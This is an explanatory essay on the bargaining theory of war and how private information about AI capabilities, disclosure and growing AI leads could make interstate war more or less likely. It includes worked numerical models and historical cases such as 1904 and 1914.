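# Private Information About AI Capabilities and the Risk of War Between States

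## Why states fight when both could gain from a deal

Governments go to war without fully knowing each other's strength. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, may become a large part of that strength. If a government could prove how far ahead its AI is, it could make war less likely by keeping a rival from overrating its chances, but it could also make war more likely by convincing the rival to fight soon, while it still can.

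The bargaining theory of war, which treats war as a failed negotiation, addresses this question most directly. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, trace it to work from the mid-1990s and report that it has since replaced older accounts in widely used textbooks. In the older accounts, states fight to win something worth more to them than what they lose in the war. Bargaining theorists start from the same conflict of interest and ask why the two sides could not settle it without fighting. They assume that leaders sensibly weigh their likely losses and their chances of winning, and Lake and Wan regard doubts about that assumption as the main challenge to the theory.

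### Fearon's puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon gave the theory its standard form. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that wars recur even though they are costly. One possible explanation is that leaders are irrational, and another is that they benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon thought both explanations important but set them aside to ask whether two rational governments, each acting as a single decision-maker, could still end up fighting.

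Every war ends in some division of whatever the two sides were fighting over. Had they agreed on that division at the start, each would have the same share and would also have kept what it lost in the war. Many scholars had thought that war breaks out simply because each side expects its gains to exceed its losses, but that expectation does not explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off. No world government exists to stop states from using force, so they are free to fight, but this does not explain why they would choose such a destructive way to settle the matter.

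### The bargaining range

In a simple model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. War reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, both greater than zero. On average, then, A gets p − cA from fighting and B gets 1 − p − cB.

A peaceful deal gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers the deal to war if x is more than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer the deal to war when x is between p − cA and p + cB. This interval is called the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total amount the war would destroy.

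If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war (p = 0.6) and fighting costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.3. Their total is 0.8 rather than 1 because fighting costs 0.2. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A settlement that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 leaves each better off by 0.1 than a war would.

If A grows stronger, so that p = 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays just as wide. A lead by itself therefore changes the terms of the deal but not the chance of war, as Lake and Wan observe of power in general. If A held only half the prize before it grew stronger, it would now rather fight, for an expected 0.7, than stay at 0.5. But B expects only 0.1 from a war, so it does better to concede 0.7 and keep 0.3. Powell explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that in a model of this kind, if both sides know everything, a satisfied state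 always prefers buying off a dissatisfied rival to fighting it, however large the concession.

The costs of war in this argument are relative to how much each side values the prize. A government that thinks its survival is at stake therefore gives the same casualties less weight, which narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. The result also requires each side to like a sure half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. Fearon doubts that many leaders have preferred the coin toss and names Hitler as a possible exception. He thinks that even when a prize cannot be divided, such as a throne, side-payments, linked issues or taking turns would usually make a deal possible. Powell argues that the real obstacle even in such cases is that the two sides cannot trust each other to keep the bargain.

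### The information problem

Under these conditions a bargaining range always exists, so an explanation of war has to show what keeps states from finding or agreeing to a deal within it. Fearon concluded that essentially two explanations do this.

One reason states fail to reach a deal is the information problem. A side has private information, meaning it knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and it has a reason to misstate it. *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* (Johnson 2026) compares this to haggling over a used car. The seller knows the car's faults and the lowest price the company will take, and the buyer knows how much money there is to spend. To get a better price, the seller may invent another interested customer, and the buyer may turn up in shabby clothes. As a result, they can lose a sale that both wanted.

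In the model, private information about strength can keep the two sides from seeing the range of deals that both would prefer to war. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, as before, but B puts its own at 0.7 because it knows something about its army that A does not. A will not take less than 0.5, and B will not take less than 0.6. Those demands add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. A deal remains possible as long as the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by less than the combined costs of war.

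Ignorance alone still does not explain war, because the two governments could share what they know, reach a common estimate, and again see the range of deals both prefer to war. But they have a reason to misstate what they know. Fearon considered a case in which B can announce how hard it would fight before A makes a demand. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, it will say whatever brings the smallest demand from A, whether it is resolute or bluffing. A knows this, so it makes the demand it would have made without the announcement, and the risk of war does not change.

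Something close to this happened in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Even if the two governments agreed about who would win, it was dangerous for one to misjudge the other's willingness to fight, because a state unsure of its rival's willingness may press for more and accept some risk of war.

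To be believed, a government has to do something that a weaker or less determined one would not dare do, such as mobilising its troops. Such actions can themselves make war more likely.

A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or conceal it to win battles. Fearon's main example of concealment is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 100 percent. Japan had better information, because its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia and its leaders knew how a decade of reform had improved their largely untested army. Most historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia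 had. But Japan could not just announce that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

Fearon questioned how often hidden strength is decisive. If it were often decisive, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that they are less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. Disagreements about strength may arise more from the difficulty of estimating it, since analysts with the same facts about a new weapon can reach different conclusions. This matters for AI because disclosure does less to resolve disagreements that don't come from missing information.

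### The commitment problem

The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which bargaining fails because a side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal later. This can happen even if both sides know everything. Johnson points out that the car comparison fails here, because courts can hold a buyer and seller to a signed contract but cannot do the same to states. Without courts, a seller would refuse a buyer who could pay only in monthly instalments after taking the car, because the buyer would then have no reason to keep paying. The sale would fail even though both sides wanted it and knew what the car was worth.

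States often struggle to reach a deal because of a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. A rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak, so it would willingly promise to treat its rival leniently later. But once it is strong, it will have an incentive to demand more, and nobody can force it to keep its promise. If the rival's expected decline is large enough relative to the losses it would suffer in a war, it does better to fight at once. Using force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is called a preventive attack.

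This argument applies even if the two governments agree completely about who is stronger today and who will be stronger in ten years. The declining state need not expect an invasion either; it attacks to avoid the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept once it is weaker. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on imported oil.

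The two problems can also work together. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. A Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have done little to reassure them, since a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there anyway. This fear made them more willing to take a risk, and they then misjudged who would fight. Fearon does not think the fear alone caused the war.

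Sometimes the concession itself causes the power shift. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought the Winter War.

A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to strike and wants to strike first. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller distinguishes this from preventive war, which a state starts because it wants to fight sooner rather than later. He adds that pre-emptive war may be legal, while merely preventive war usually is not.

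Fearon compares pre-emption to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to an open gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the model, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1. Then neither side gains by attacking only if A's share is between 0.55 and 0.65, a range half as wide as the original. If the advantage of surprise grows further, so that A's chances are 0.75 and 0.45, no division will prevent an attack. Fearon doubts that states often reach that extreme. Even in 1914, leaders with an exaggerated faith in striking first did not conclude that war must come whatever the terms, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. A first-strike advantage more plausibly makes war likelier by narrowing the range of acceptable deals, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

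### What AI changes

Relative AI standing means how far one state is ahead of or behind another in AI, including whether the gap is growing. Proof of how strong a state's AI is today could bring two conflicting estimates of p together, but proof of how strong it will be in two years cannot make anyone's promises more binding, and may show a rival that its own position is about to get worse. A government that lets a rival examine its best unreleased model reveals both how strong its AI is now and, to anyone who remembers last year's model, how fast it is improving.

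AI makes the information problem worse because outsiders find it hard to assess the datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters where progress happens. Sarah Kreps contrasts this with nuclear forces, where rivals could count missiles (Kreps and colleagues).

AI may also worsen the commitment problem, because a lead in AI may grow. Enthusiasts expect self-improving systems to quickly bring explosive economic growth and new military capabilities. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether that prospect could tempt states into war, either to secure such advantages or to deny them to a rival. Mueller considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the race, and holds that leaders' beliefs about the pace of progress matter more than the pace itself. He also notes that a state could attack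 an AI programme in some ways and lose very little by it. By Fearon's reasoning, such attacks leave a narrow bargaining range unless the victim can inflict losses on the attacker in some other way.

These arguments lead to four positions on disclosure. Kreps holds that uncertainty about rivals' AI drives miscalculation, so letting states observe each other's progress should make war less likely. Powell's work supports the opposite worry, that proof of a growing lead may invite an attack, because a large and rapid power shift can cause war even when both sides know everything. A third position draws on *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), which models a state that may not know its own strength and finds that peace holds when learning it is too burdensome. Fearon, in a chapter of the 2025 collection, argues that nuclear weapons will keep protecting the states that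 have them, so being behind in AI matters much less than many people fear.

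## Why hidden AI strength may lead to war

Kreps's case for letting states observe each other's AI rests on the information problem. A simple calculation shows how serious that problem can be. Suppose B has built military AI in secret and A does not know how well it works. B would win a war with probability 0.3 if the AI works badly (B is weak) and 0.6 if it works well (B is strong). The prize is again worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A makes B a final offer, and if B refuses, they fight.

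### The risk-return trade-off

Weak B expects 0.2 from a war, and strong B expects 0.5. Each will accept any offer that at least matches what it expects from war. A can guarantee peace by offering 0.5 and keeping 0.5. If A offers only 0.2, weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but strong B refuses and A expects 0.3 from the war that follows.

A's better choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to B being strong. The low offer brings A an average of 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.8 − 0.5q, which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6. If q is 0.4, A expects 0.6 from the low offer and 0.5 from the safe one. So it offers 0.2, accepting a 40 percent chance of a war that would destroy 0.2 of value.

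A must choose between a generous offer that B will surely accept and a stingier one that may lead to war. Bargaining theorists call this choice the risk-return trade-off. The political scientists Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, count it among the most widely accepted explanations of war between rational states. In their general version of the model, A makes the stingier offer when q is below a threshold. The threshold is the difference between B's two possible chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and the total cost of war. Here that is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6.

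The formula shows why uncertainty about AI could be especially dangerous. If nobody outside B can tell whether AI helps its armed forces slightly or transforms them, B's possible chances of winning are far apart. If those chances are 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.3 and 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.75, so A gambles even when it thinks B is probably strong. Higher costs of war lower the threshold. Doubling each side's cost in the original example reduces it to about 0.43.

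If A had proof of how strong B was, the risk of war would end. A would offer 0.5 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, and both would accept. Before learning which B it faced, A could expect 0.68, compared with 0.6 from the gamble. The gain of 0.08 is the 40 percent chance of war multiplied by the 0.2 that war would destroy.

Even incomplete proof can lead A to make the safe offer. If an inspection convinced A that B's chance of winning was either 0.5 or 0.6, the threshold for making that offer would fall to one third, which is below q = 0.4.

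Unreliable evidence, however, can cause a war that would not have happened without it. Suppose A initially puts the probability that B is strong at q = 0.7 and so intends to offer 0.5. A then sees a public indicator of B's AI, such as a test score, that wrongly shows a strong B as weak 30 percent of the time and a weak B as strong equally often. If the indicator shows weakness, A's estimate falls to 0.5 and it offers 0.2 instead. If B is actually strong, it will refuse and fight. The indicator therefore raises the chance of war from zero to 21 percent (0.7 × 0.3). This result supports accurate disclosure, not every increase in what rivals can see.

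### Why B's word is not enough

B could tell A that its AI works. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A would ignore it because, as Fearon explained, if A believed it, weak B could gain 0.3 by saying the same. To convince A, strong B has to do something that weak B could copy only by giving up more than 0.3.

Fearon lists five common ways for a government to back its claims with actions it would be less willing to take if it were bluffing: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad, and exposing itself to punishment at home if it backs down. A government that expects many similar disputes may also tell the truth to protect its reputation.

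A government may also have reasons not to ask its rival directly. In July 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, avoided asking directly what Britain would do in a war because he did not want to reveal how firmly Germany backed Austria, which would have made Germany look like the aggressor. He also worried that Britain and France took German warnings for a bluff and were bluffing in return. In Fearon's account, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

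Slantchev and Tarar contrast crisis bargaining with trade in a risky asset. A trader with good private information wants to hide it so that the other party will still agree to the deal, but a strong state in a crisis wants its rival to know it is strong, because it would rather receive concessions than fight for them.

### Who gains from proof

A strong B might not choose to prove its strength. In the example, it expects 0.5 from fighting and receives the same 0.5 if A knows the truth. A gets the whole 0.2 that peace saves, because A makes the final offer and never has to give B more than B could expect from war.

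Strong B may lose by disclosing its strength. If proving that its AI works means showing A something that helps A defend against it, B's chance of winning might fall from 0.6 to 0.55. A would then offer 0.45, and B would have done better to keep quiet and fight.

Strong B gains from proving its strength only if it keeps part of what avoiding war saves. A would accept any deal that leaves it more than the 0.3 it expects from fighting strong B, so B's share could be anything between 0.5 and 0.7. If the two split the saving equally, B gets 0.6, which makes proof worth 0.1 to B. B would accept any loss smaller than 0.1 to provide that proof, so cheap and safe verification methods matter.

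Weak B never gains when A learns that it is weak. If q is above 0.6, A offers 0.5 whether B is weak or strong, and weak B receives 0.3 more than it would if A knew it was weak. There would be no war in this case even without disclosure, so disclosure would only move 0.3 from B to A. A government can therefore have good reason to resist transparency even if it does not want to fight.

These results depend on A having all the bargaining power. Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge later work by Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu, who found that when A has less, the two sides may reach a deal without gambling. Hidden strength makes war possible in such models, but not inevitable.

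### Kreps's case for fast and visible progress

Sarah Kreps applies the argument to AI in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. She sees more danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI than in its arrival. During that period, states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are.

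Kreps draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. If those other states cannot tell whether a new capability is for defence or attack, they assume the worst and build up their own forces. They may also fear that they will face a stronger enemy if they wait. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the equivalent period for AI, and if rivals could see that progress, they would have less reason to imagine the worst.

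Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, since governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or what sanctions would do to their own economies. If states and companies built such simulations separately but tested them by common rules, rivals might come to expect similar consequences from the same action. That would help with honest disagreements about how a war would go, but states would still have an incentive to mislead. B could gain as much by feeding a shared simulation flattering data about its forces as by boasting.

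Her argument assumes moderate transparency. Governments and leading companies can observe results on published tests, the scale of training and other signs of capability, but the models' design and training data stay secret. She describes transparency as a confounding factor, and it is an important one, because a fast but secret race would not give rivals the information she thinks would calm them.

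Kreps describes transparency as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up while its rival does not may end up at a disadvantage. China, for example, might decide that secrecy gives it an advantage in strategic deception. She also warns that development could splinter into many opaque systems that fall just short of AGI and fail in unpredictable ways. Leaders might rely too heavily on a shared system with flawed assumptions, or act on a false output and escalate a crisis by accident. To reduce secrecy, she proposes that states open up in small, verifiable steps, using records of computing power, hardware audits and patterns of energy use. To deal with false outputs, she wants militaries to test the systems early and agree in advance on how to respond to errors.

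A further difficulty is that she wants states to observe signs of capability, but thinks the most dangerous uncertainty is about how rivals judge risk and where they draw their red lines. Suppose A knows that B would win with probability 0.6, but does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B would accept an offer of 0.5 in either case, but would accept 0.3 only if war would cost it 0.3. A does better to offer 0.3 and risk war whenever it thinks the chance that B's cost is only 0.1 is below one half. Full disclosure of B's AI capabilities would not reduce this risk.

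In the same volume, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objects to speed, arguing that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners. They now give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas they sometimes used to hold models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their published safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. He expects such shortcuts to have more serious consequences as governments adopt the technology for national security.

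Brundage describes a "flash war," by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would respond to each other too quickly for people to understand what was happening in time to stop it. This could happen even if neither side had hidden anything.

Brundage also fears that a state might attack because it believes a rival is about to develop AI that could neutralise the attacker's nuclear weapons. He calls this pre-emptive war, though by Mueller's definition it is preventive. The LessWrong forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also predicts a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence, and attributes it more to the commitment problem than to private information.

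Brundage draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. The superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after years of developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction, holding talks between their militaries and agreeing on confidence-building measures. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, which would leave no time for that. Rapid progress also makes disclosures go out of date sooner. Proof that B was weak in January is little use to A in June if B has trained two new generations of models since.

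Kreps and Brundage also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years off, although systems with some of its properties might arrive sooner. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period is already short and there is little to gain by shortening it further. Both favour letting rivals see more, and Brundage proposes independent audits and advance notice of major new models. The bargaining argument supports this openness but not Kreps's preference for speed.

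### Whether two rational states can both be optimistic

The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the best-known version of the idea that hidden strength causes war. He wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength", and attributed such disagreements largely to national moods that had no basis in fact. Fearon corrected him by pointing out that two states can agree completely about their relative strength and still go to war, as the case of B's unknown costs shows.

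Later writers used Blainey's idea to explain how rational states might come to fight. In their explanation, war results from mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one, as they did for Russia and Japan in 1904. Statistical studies can test whether such optimism predicts war, but some theorists doubt that it could cause war between rational states even in principle.

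In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argued that two states could not go to war merely because each privately expected to win. They illustrated this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play. But if Bob reasons the same way, he will play only with a 4 or higher, so her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or higher. Bob will do the same, so a 5 can also at best tie. That leaves only a 6, and if both played only with a 6 they would always tie and lose the fee, so they never play. Fey and Ramsay think two governments with encouraging intelligence reports should reason the same way, each taking the other's readiness to fight as a sign that its own chances are worse than it thought.

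They proved a general version of this result. For each state to prefer war, its chance of winning, averaged over all the situations in which the two would fight, must exceed its share of a settlement by at least its costs of war. The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so adding the conditions together would make 1 at least as large as 1 plus both states' costs of war, which is impossible. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news. It may fail if the two governments start from different beliefs that no private information explains. That exception could matter for advanced AI, since states have little shared experience of its effects in war.

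The proof also requires the assumptions that war happens only if both sides stand firm and that either side can always choose a settlement whose terms do not depend on who asked for it. Fey and Ramsay used these assumptions to rule out other causes of war and test mutual optimism by itself, though they did not think every crisis fit them.

Slantchev and Tarar replied that Fey and Ramsay's assumptions guarantee peace whatever the two sides know. In their example, two states are equally likely to win a war over something worth 1. Fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 0.25, so each expects 0.25 from war. The proposed settlement gives the first state 0.8 and the second 0.2, so the second would rather fight, even though neither has private information. Yet Fey and Ramsay's rules prevent war, because the first state can choose to negotiate and the second must then accept its 0.2. In a real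 dispute, the second state could attack without the first's consent.

Another objection from Fey and Ramsay applies directly to the example of A and B, where war follows only because A's first offer is final. When strong B turns down 0.2, A realises that B is strong and would now much rather offer 0.5 than fight. If the two governments had a hotline, A could call and make that offer.

Slantchev and Tarar answered that A may still be too optimistic after a refusal if B could be one of more than two types. Suppose B's chance of winning might be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. When B rejects the lowest offer, A may conclude that B's chance is probably 0.5 and make a second offer that the strongest B would also reject. They also found that if A could always prevent war by making another offer, A would never concede anything, because B's refusals would carry no threat. A can learn from a refusal only if refusing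 is dangerous enough that a weak B would not risk it.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) drop the assumption that either side can impose peace, and still conclude that mutual optimism is the wrong explanation for war. They compare it to an office shared by two students. If the light is on whenever both are in, it may seem that it takes both of them to cause this, but the light is also on when only one is there. Similarly, when either state can start a war, optimism on one side is enough to create a risk, and in some of their models war breaks out even though neither side is optimistic. They also argue that Slantchev and Tarar's reasoning is circular, because it defines a state as optimistic exactly when its beliefs lead it to make the offer that risks war.

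Much of this disagreement is about definitions, as the example of A and B shows. With q at 0.4, A puts its chance of winning at 0.58 and strong B puts its own at 0.6. These estimates add up to 1.18, so the two are mutually optimistic in the usual sense. For models with bargaining, Fey and Ramsay use a stricter test, under which mutual optimism exists only if the two sides' beliefs leave no deal that both prefer to war. A and B don't meet this test. A expects 0.48 from fighting and B expects 0.5, which add up to 0.98, so both would prefer a deal that gives B 0.51. A offers B only 0.2 anyway, because it hopes that B is weak.

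Hidden strength can therefore lead to war whether or not one calls the cause mutual optimism, and Fey and Ramsay never denied that private information could cause war in other ways. Their dice argument would rule out such a war only if each state could stop it alone on terms it could accept. In the example, A's uncertainty is enough to cause the war, and the war would be prevented if A alone learned the truth.

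*Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) offers another reason why rational states might both stay optimistic. A government may be ready to fight because its intelligence suggests its chances are good, or because it cares so much about the issue that it will fight even if they are poor. Its rival cannot tell which from its readiness to fight alone, and would need proof of its military strength. If Bob might play with a 2 because he enjoys the game, Alice learns much less about his die when he agrees to play. Debs applies this to 1914. When Russia ordered general mobilisation, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Russian officials arguably had little confidence of winning but were determined to fight, so their decision gave Germany no clear reason to doubt its own chances.

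Fey and Ramsay also describe how better information can lead to war. When the terms of peace are fixed, two optimistic states may still hold back, because each takes into account what the other may know. Giving one of them full information can leave only one side optimistic, and war then follows. In the example of A and B, disclosure keeps the peace because A can raise its offer from 0.2 to 0.5 when it sees proof of B's strength. If A's government could not offer more than 0.2, perhaps because of opposition at home, a strong B would fight however much A knew.

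## Why revealing a growing lead may invite attack

Even a government that is free to offer its rival as much as it likes may find no offer large enough to keep the peace. In that case, proving that its lead in AI is growing gives the rival a reason to fight at once.

### When no offer is large enough

Powell worked out when a growing state can no longer prevent war by offering concessions. In each round of his model, two states divide a new prize worth 1, such as a year's income from a disputed territory. Either state can go to war for the whole stream of prizes, but fighting destroys part of it. Neither has any private information. State 1 is weaker than state 2 for now but is about to grow stronger.

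To keep the peace, state 1 must offer state 2 at least as much as state 2 could expect from fighting now. State 1 can give up this round's entire prize and promise a share of later ones, but state 2 will believe only promises that leave state 1 at least as much as it could win by force by then. State 2 attacks if the whole current prize plus the most that state 1 can credibly promise is worth less to it than war.

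Powell writes the condition for war as follows:

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

M1(t) and M2(t) are what states 1 and 2 can each secure by fighting in round t. B is the value of the whole stream of prizes, and δ, which is below 1, is the weight both states give to the next round relative to this one. The left side is the shift in power, or how much more state 1 can secure by force in the next round than in this one. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting. If the shift is larger than the saving, they cannot avoid war.

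The condition is simpler if the states care almost as much about the future as about the present. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and state 1's chance of winning rises once, by Δ. War then follows if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough, and if it would destroy a fifth, the rise must exceed 25 points. If war would destroy half, no rise is large enough, which is one reason nuclear deterrence matters so much to this argument.

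Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, rearranges Powell's condition and finds that, for a given shift in power and a given benefit from avoiding war, war is more likely when the growing state starts out weaker, because its rival has more to gain from fighting immediately. A country with the world's best AI but modest armed forces would start from such a weak position.

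Powell's discussion of the 1930s shows how learning about an opponent can bring war closer. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but did not want to rush to conclusions. Britain and France made increasingly large concessions in the hope of satisfying Hitler. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. Britain then became more willing to fight, although a standard model of the information problem predicts that war becomes less likely as this kind of uncertainty falls. Some uncertainty remained on both sides.

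A state may also attack because peace has become too expensive to defend. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of staying ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could inflict on the United States. He feared that paying for this indefinitely would lead to war or to some form of dictatorship, and wondered whether the country might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. He considered this even though, as Powell points out, he apparently thought deterrence would work. A government that learned how much it would have to spend every year to keep up with a rival's AI might reason the same way.

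### How proof of growth can cause a war

An example with illustrative numbers shows how disclosure can turn an information problem into a commitment problem. Two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and they value both equally. The leader, which is ahead in AI, makes the offers. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner of a war today takes both prizes.

The leader has not yet turned its AI into military strength, so its rival would win a war today with probability 0.7. Tomorrow that probability will fall to 0.1 if the lead is growing and stay at 0.7 if it is not. Only the leader knows today whether the lead is growing, but both states will know tomorrow.

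War today is worth 1.2 to the rival, which has a 0.7 chance of winning two prizes and loses 0.2 by fighting. The value of peace depends on what the leader will have to offer tomorrow. If the lead is not growing, the rival could expect 0.5 from a war tomorrow, so the leader will have to offer it 0.5. If the lead is growing, the rival would lose more by fighting tomorrow than it could expect to win, so the leader will not have to offer it anything.

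Suppose the leader proves that its lead is growing. Even if it hands over the whole of today's prize, peace is worth only 1.0 to the rival, so the rival attacks. The leader would promise part of tomorrow's prize as well, but the rival has no reason to believe that promise.

Now suppose there is no proof and the rival puts the probability that the lead is growing at 0.4. The rival then expects 0.3 tomorrow, so an offer of 0.9 today is enough to keep the peace. The leader is willing to make that offer whether or not its lead is growing, because it could expect only 0.4 from a war. Proof would raise the chance of war from zero to 0.4.

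If the rival is more suspicious, disclosure makes war less likely. A rival that sees a 0.7 probability that the lead is growing expects only 0.15 tomorrow, so it would need 1.05 today to accept peace, which is more than the leader has to give. War is therefore certain if the leader stays silent. Disclosure reduces the chance of war to 0.7, because a leader whose lead is not growing can show this and secure peace by giving the rival 0.7 today.

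The threshold is a suspicion level of 0.6, at which the rival would need all of today's prize to stay at peace. Disclosure does the most harm just below the threshold, raising the chance of war from zero to 0.59 when suspicion is 0.59. It does the most good just above the threshold, lowering the chance of war from one to 0.61 when suspicion is 0.61. A leader near the threshold would need to know its rival's suspicions very precisely to make a good decision about disclosure.

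Below the threshold, a leader whose lead is growing enjoys peace only because its rival doesn't know the truth. The rival gets 0.9 over the two days but could have expected 1.2 from attacking, so it has a reason to spy. At a suspicion of 0.4, a rival that secretly learned the truth would attack if the lead was growing and accept the 0.9 if it was not. Its expected payoff would rise from 1.2 to 1.32, and the chance of war would be 0.4, the same as if the leader had disclosed everything.

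Even if the rival has no spies, a leader whose lead is growing may not avoid attack by keeping quiet. A leader whose lead is not growing would want to prove it, because it could then concede 0.7 today instead of 0.9. If it can prove this easily, the rival will take silence to mean that the lead is growing, and will attack. If the rival initially puts the probability of a growing lead at 0.4, the chance of war is again 0.4, even though a leader with a growing lead has revealed nothing. A voluntary inspection scheme could have this effect, since the states with the least to hide would join first and the others would then appear to be hiding something.

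Silence hides a leader's growth only if leaders that are not growing also stay silent. They might do so if proving that they are not growing would lose them more than the 0.2 it would save, or if they cannot prove it. A state can show that its AI is improving by demonstrating a new model, but to show that it is not improving, it has to convince others that it is not hiding a better one.

War in this example also depends on the leader's power to dictate tomorrow's terms. A leader whose lead had grown would accept as little as 0.7 tomorrow rather than fight. If the rival could set the terms, it would get the other 0.3, and peace would be worth up to 1.3 to it, more than the 1.2 it expects from war. The example therefore does not meet Powell's condition, under which no bargaining arrangement can keep the peace. It would meet the condition if war cost each side only 0.1, because the rival would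 then expect 1.3 from fighting today and at most 1.2 from peace, whoever made tomorrow's offer.

Mueller notes that the leading state might also attack, if it already had AGI and wanted to preserve its advantage (Kreps and colleagues). Proof that a competitor was catching up would alarm such a state. According to RAND research quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last.

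All of this assumes that both sides know their interests conflict. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, considers a declining state that is unsure whether they do. It finds that limited containment, short of war, gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake cooperation. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and can dissuade the declining state from preventive war even if the power shift is large. In such a case, a leading state that proved only the size of its lead would leave its rival unsure of its intentions, which are what the rival most needs to know.

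### When the growth is a choice

In the example, nobody decides whether the lead grows, but states can often choose whether to pursue a large advantage. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments. According to Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, economic growth rarely produces shifts of that size. The explosive growth that some people expect from AI would be an exception.

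Debs and Monteiro found that peace prevails when a rival can see a state's investment decision perfectly, because the state does not make a dangerous investment that the rival would answer with preventive war. The danger arises when the rival might not detect the investment. The state may then be tempted to build up in secret and present its new strength as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

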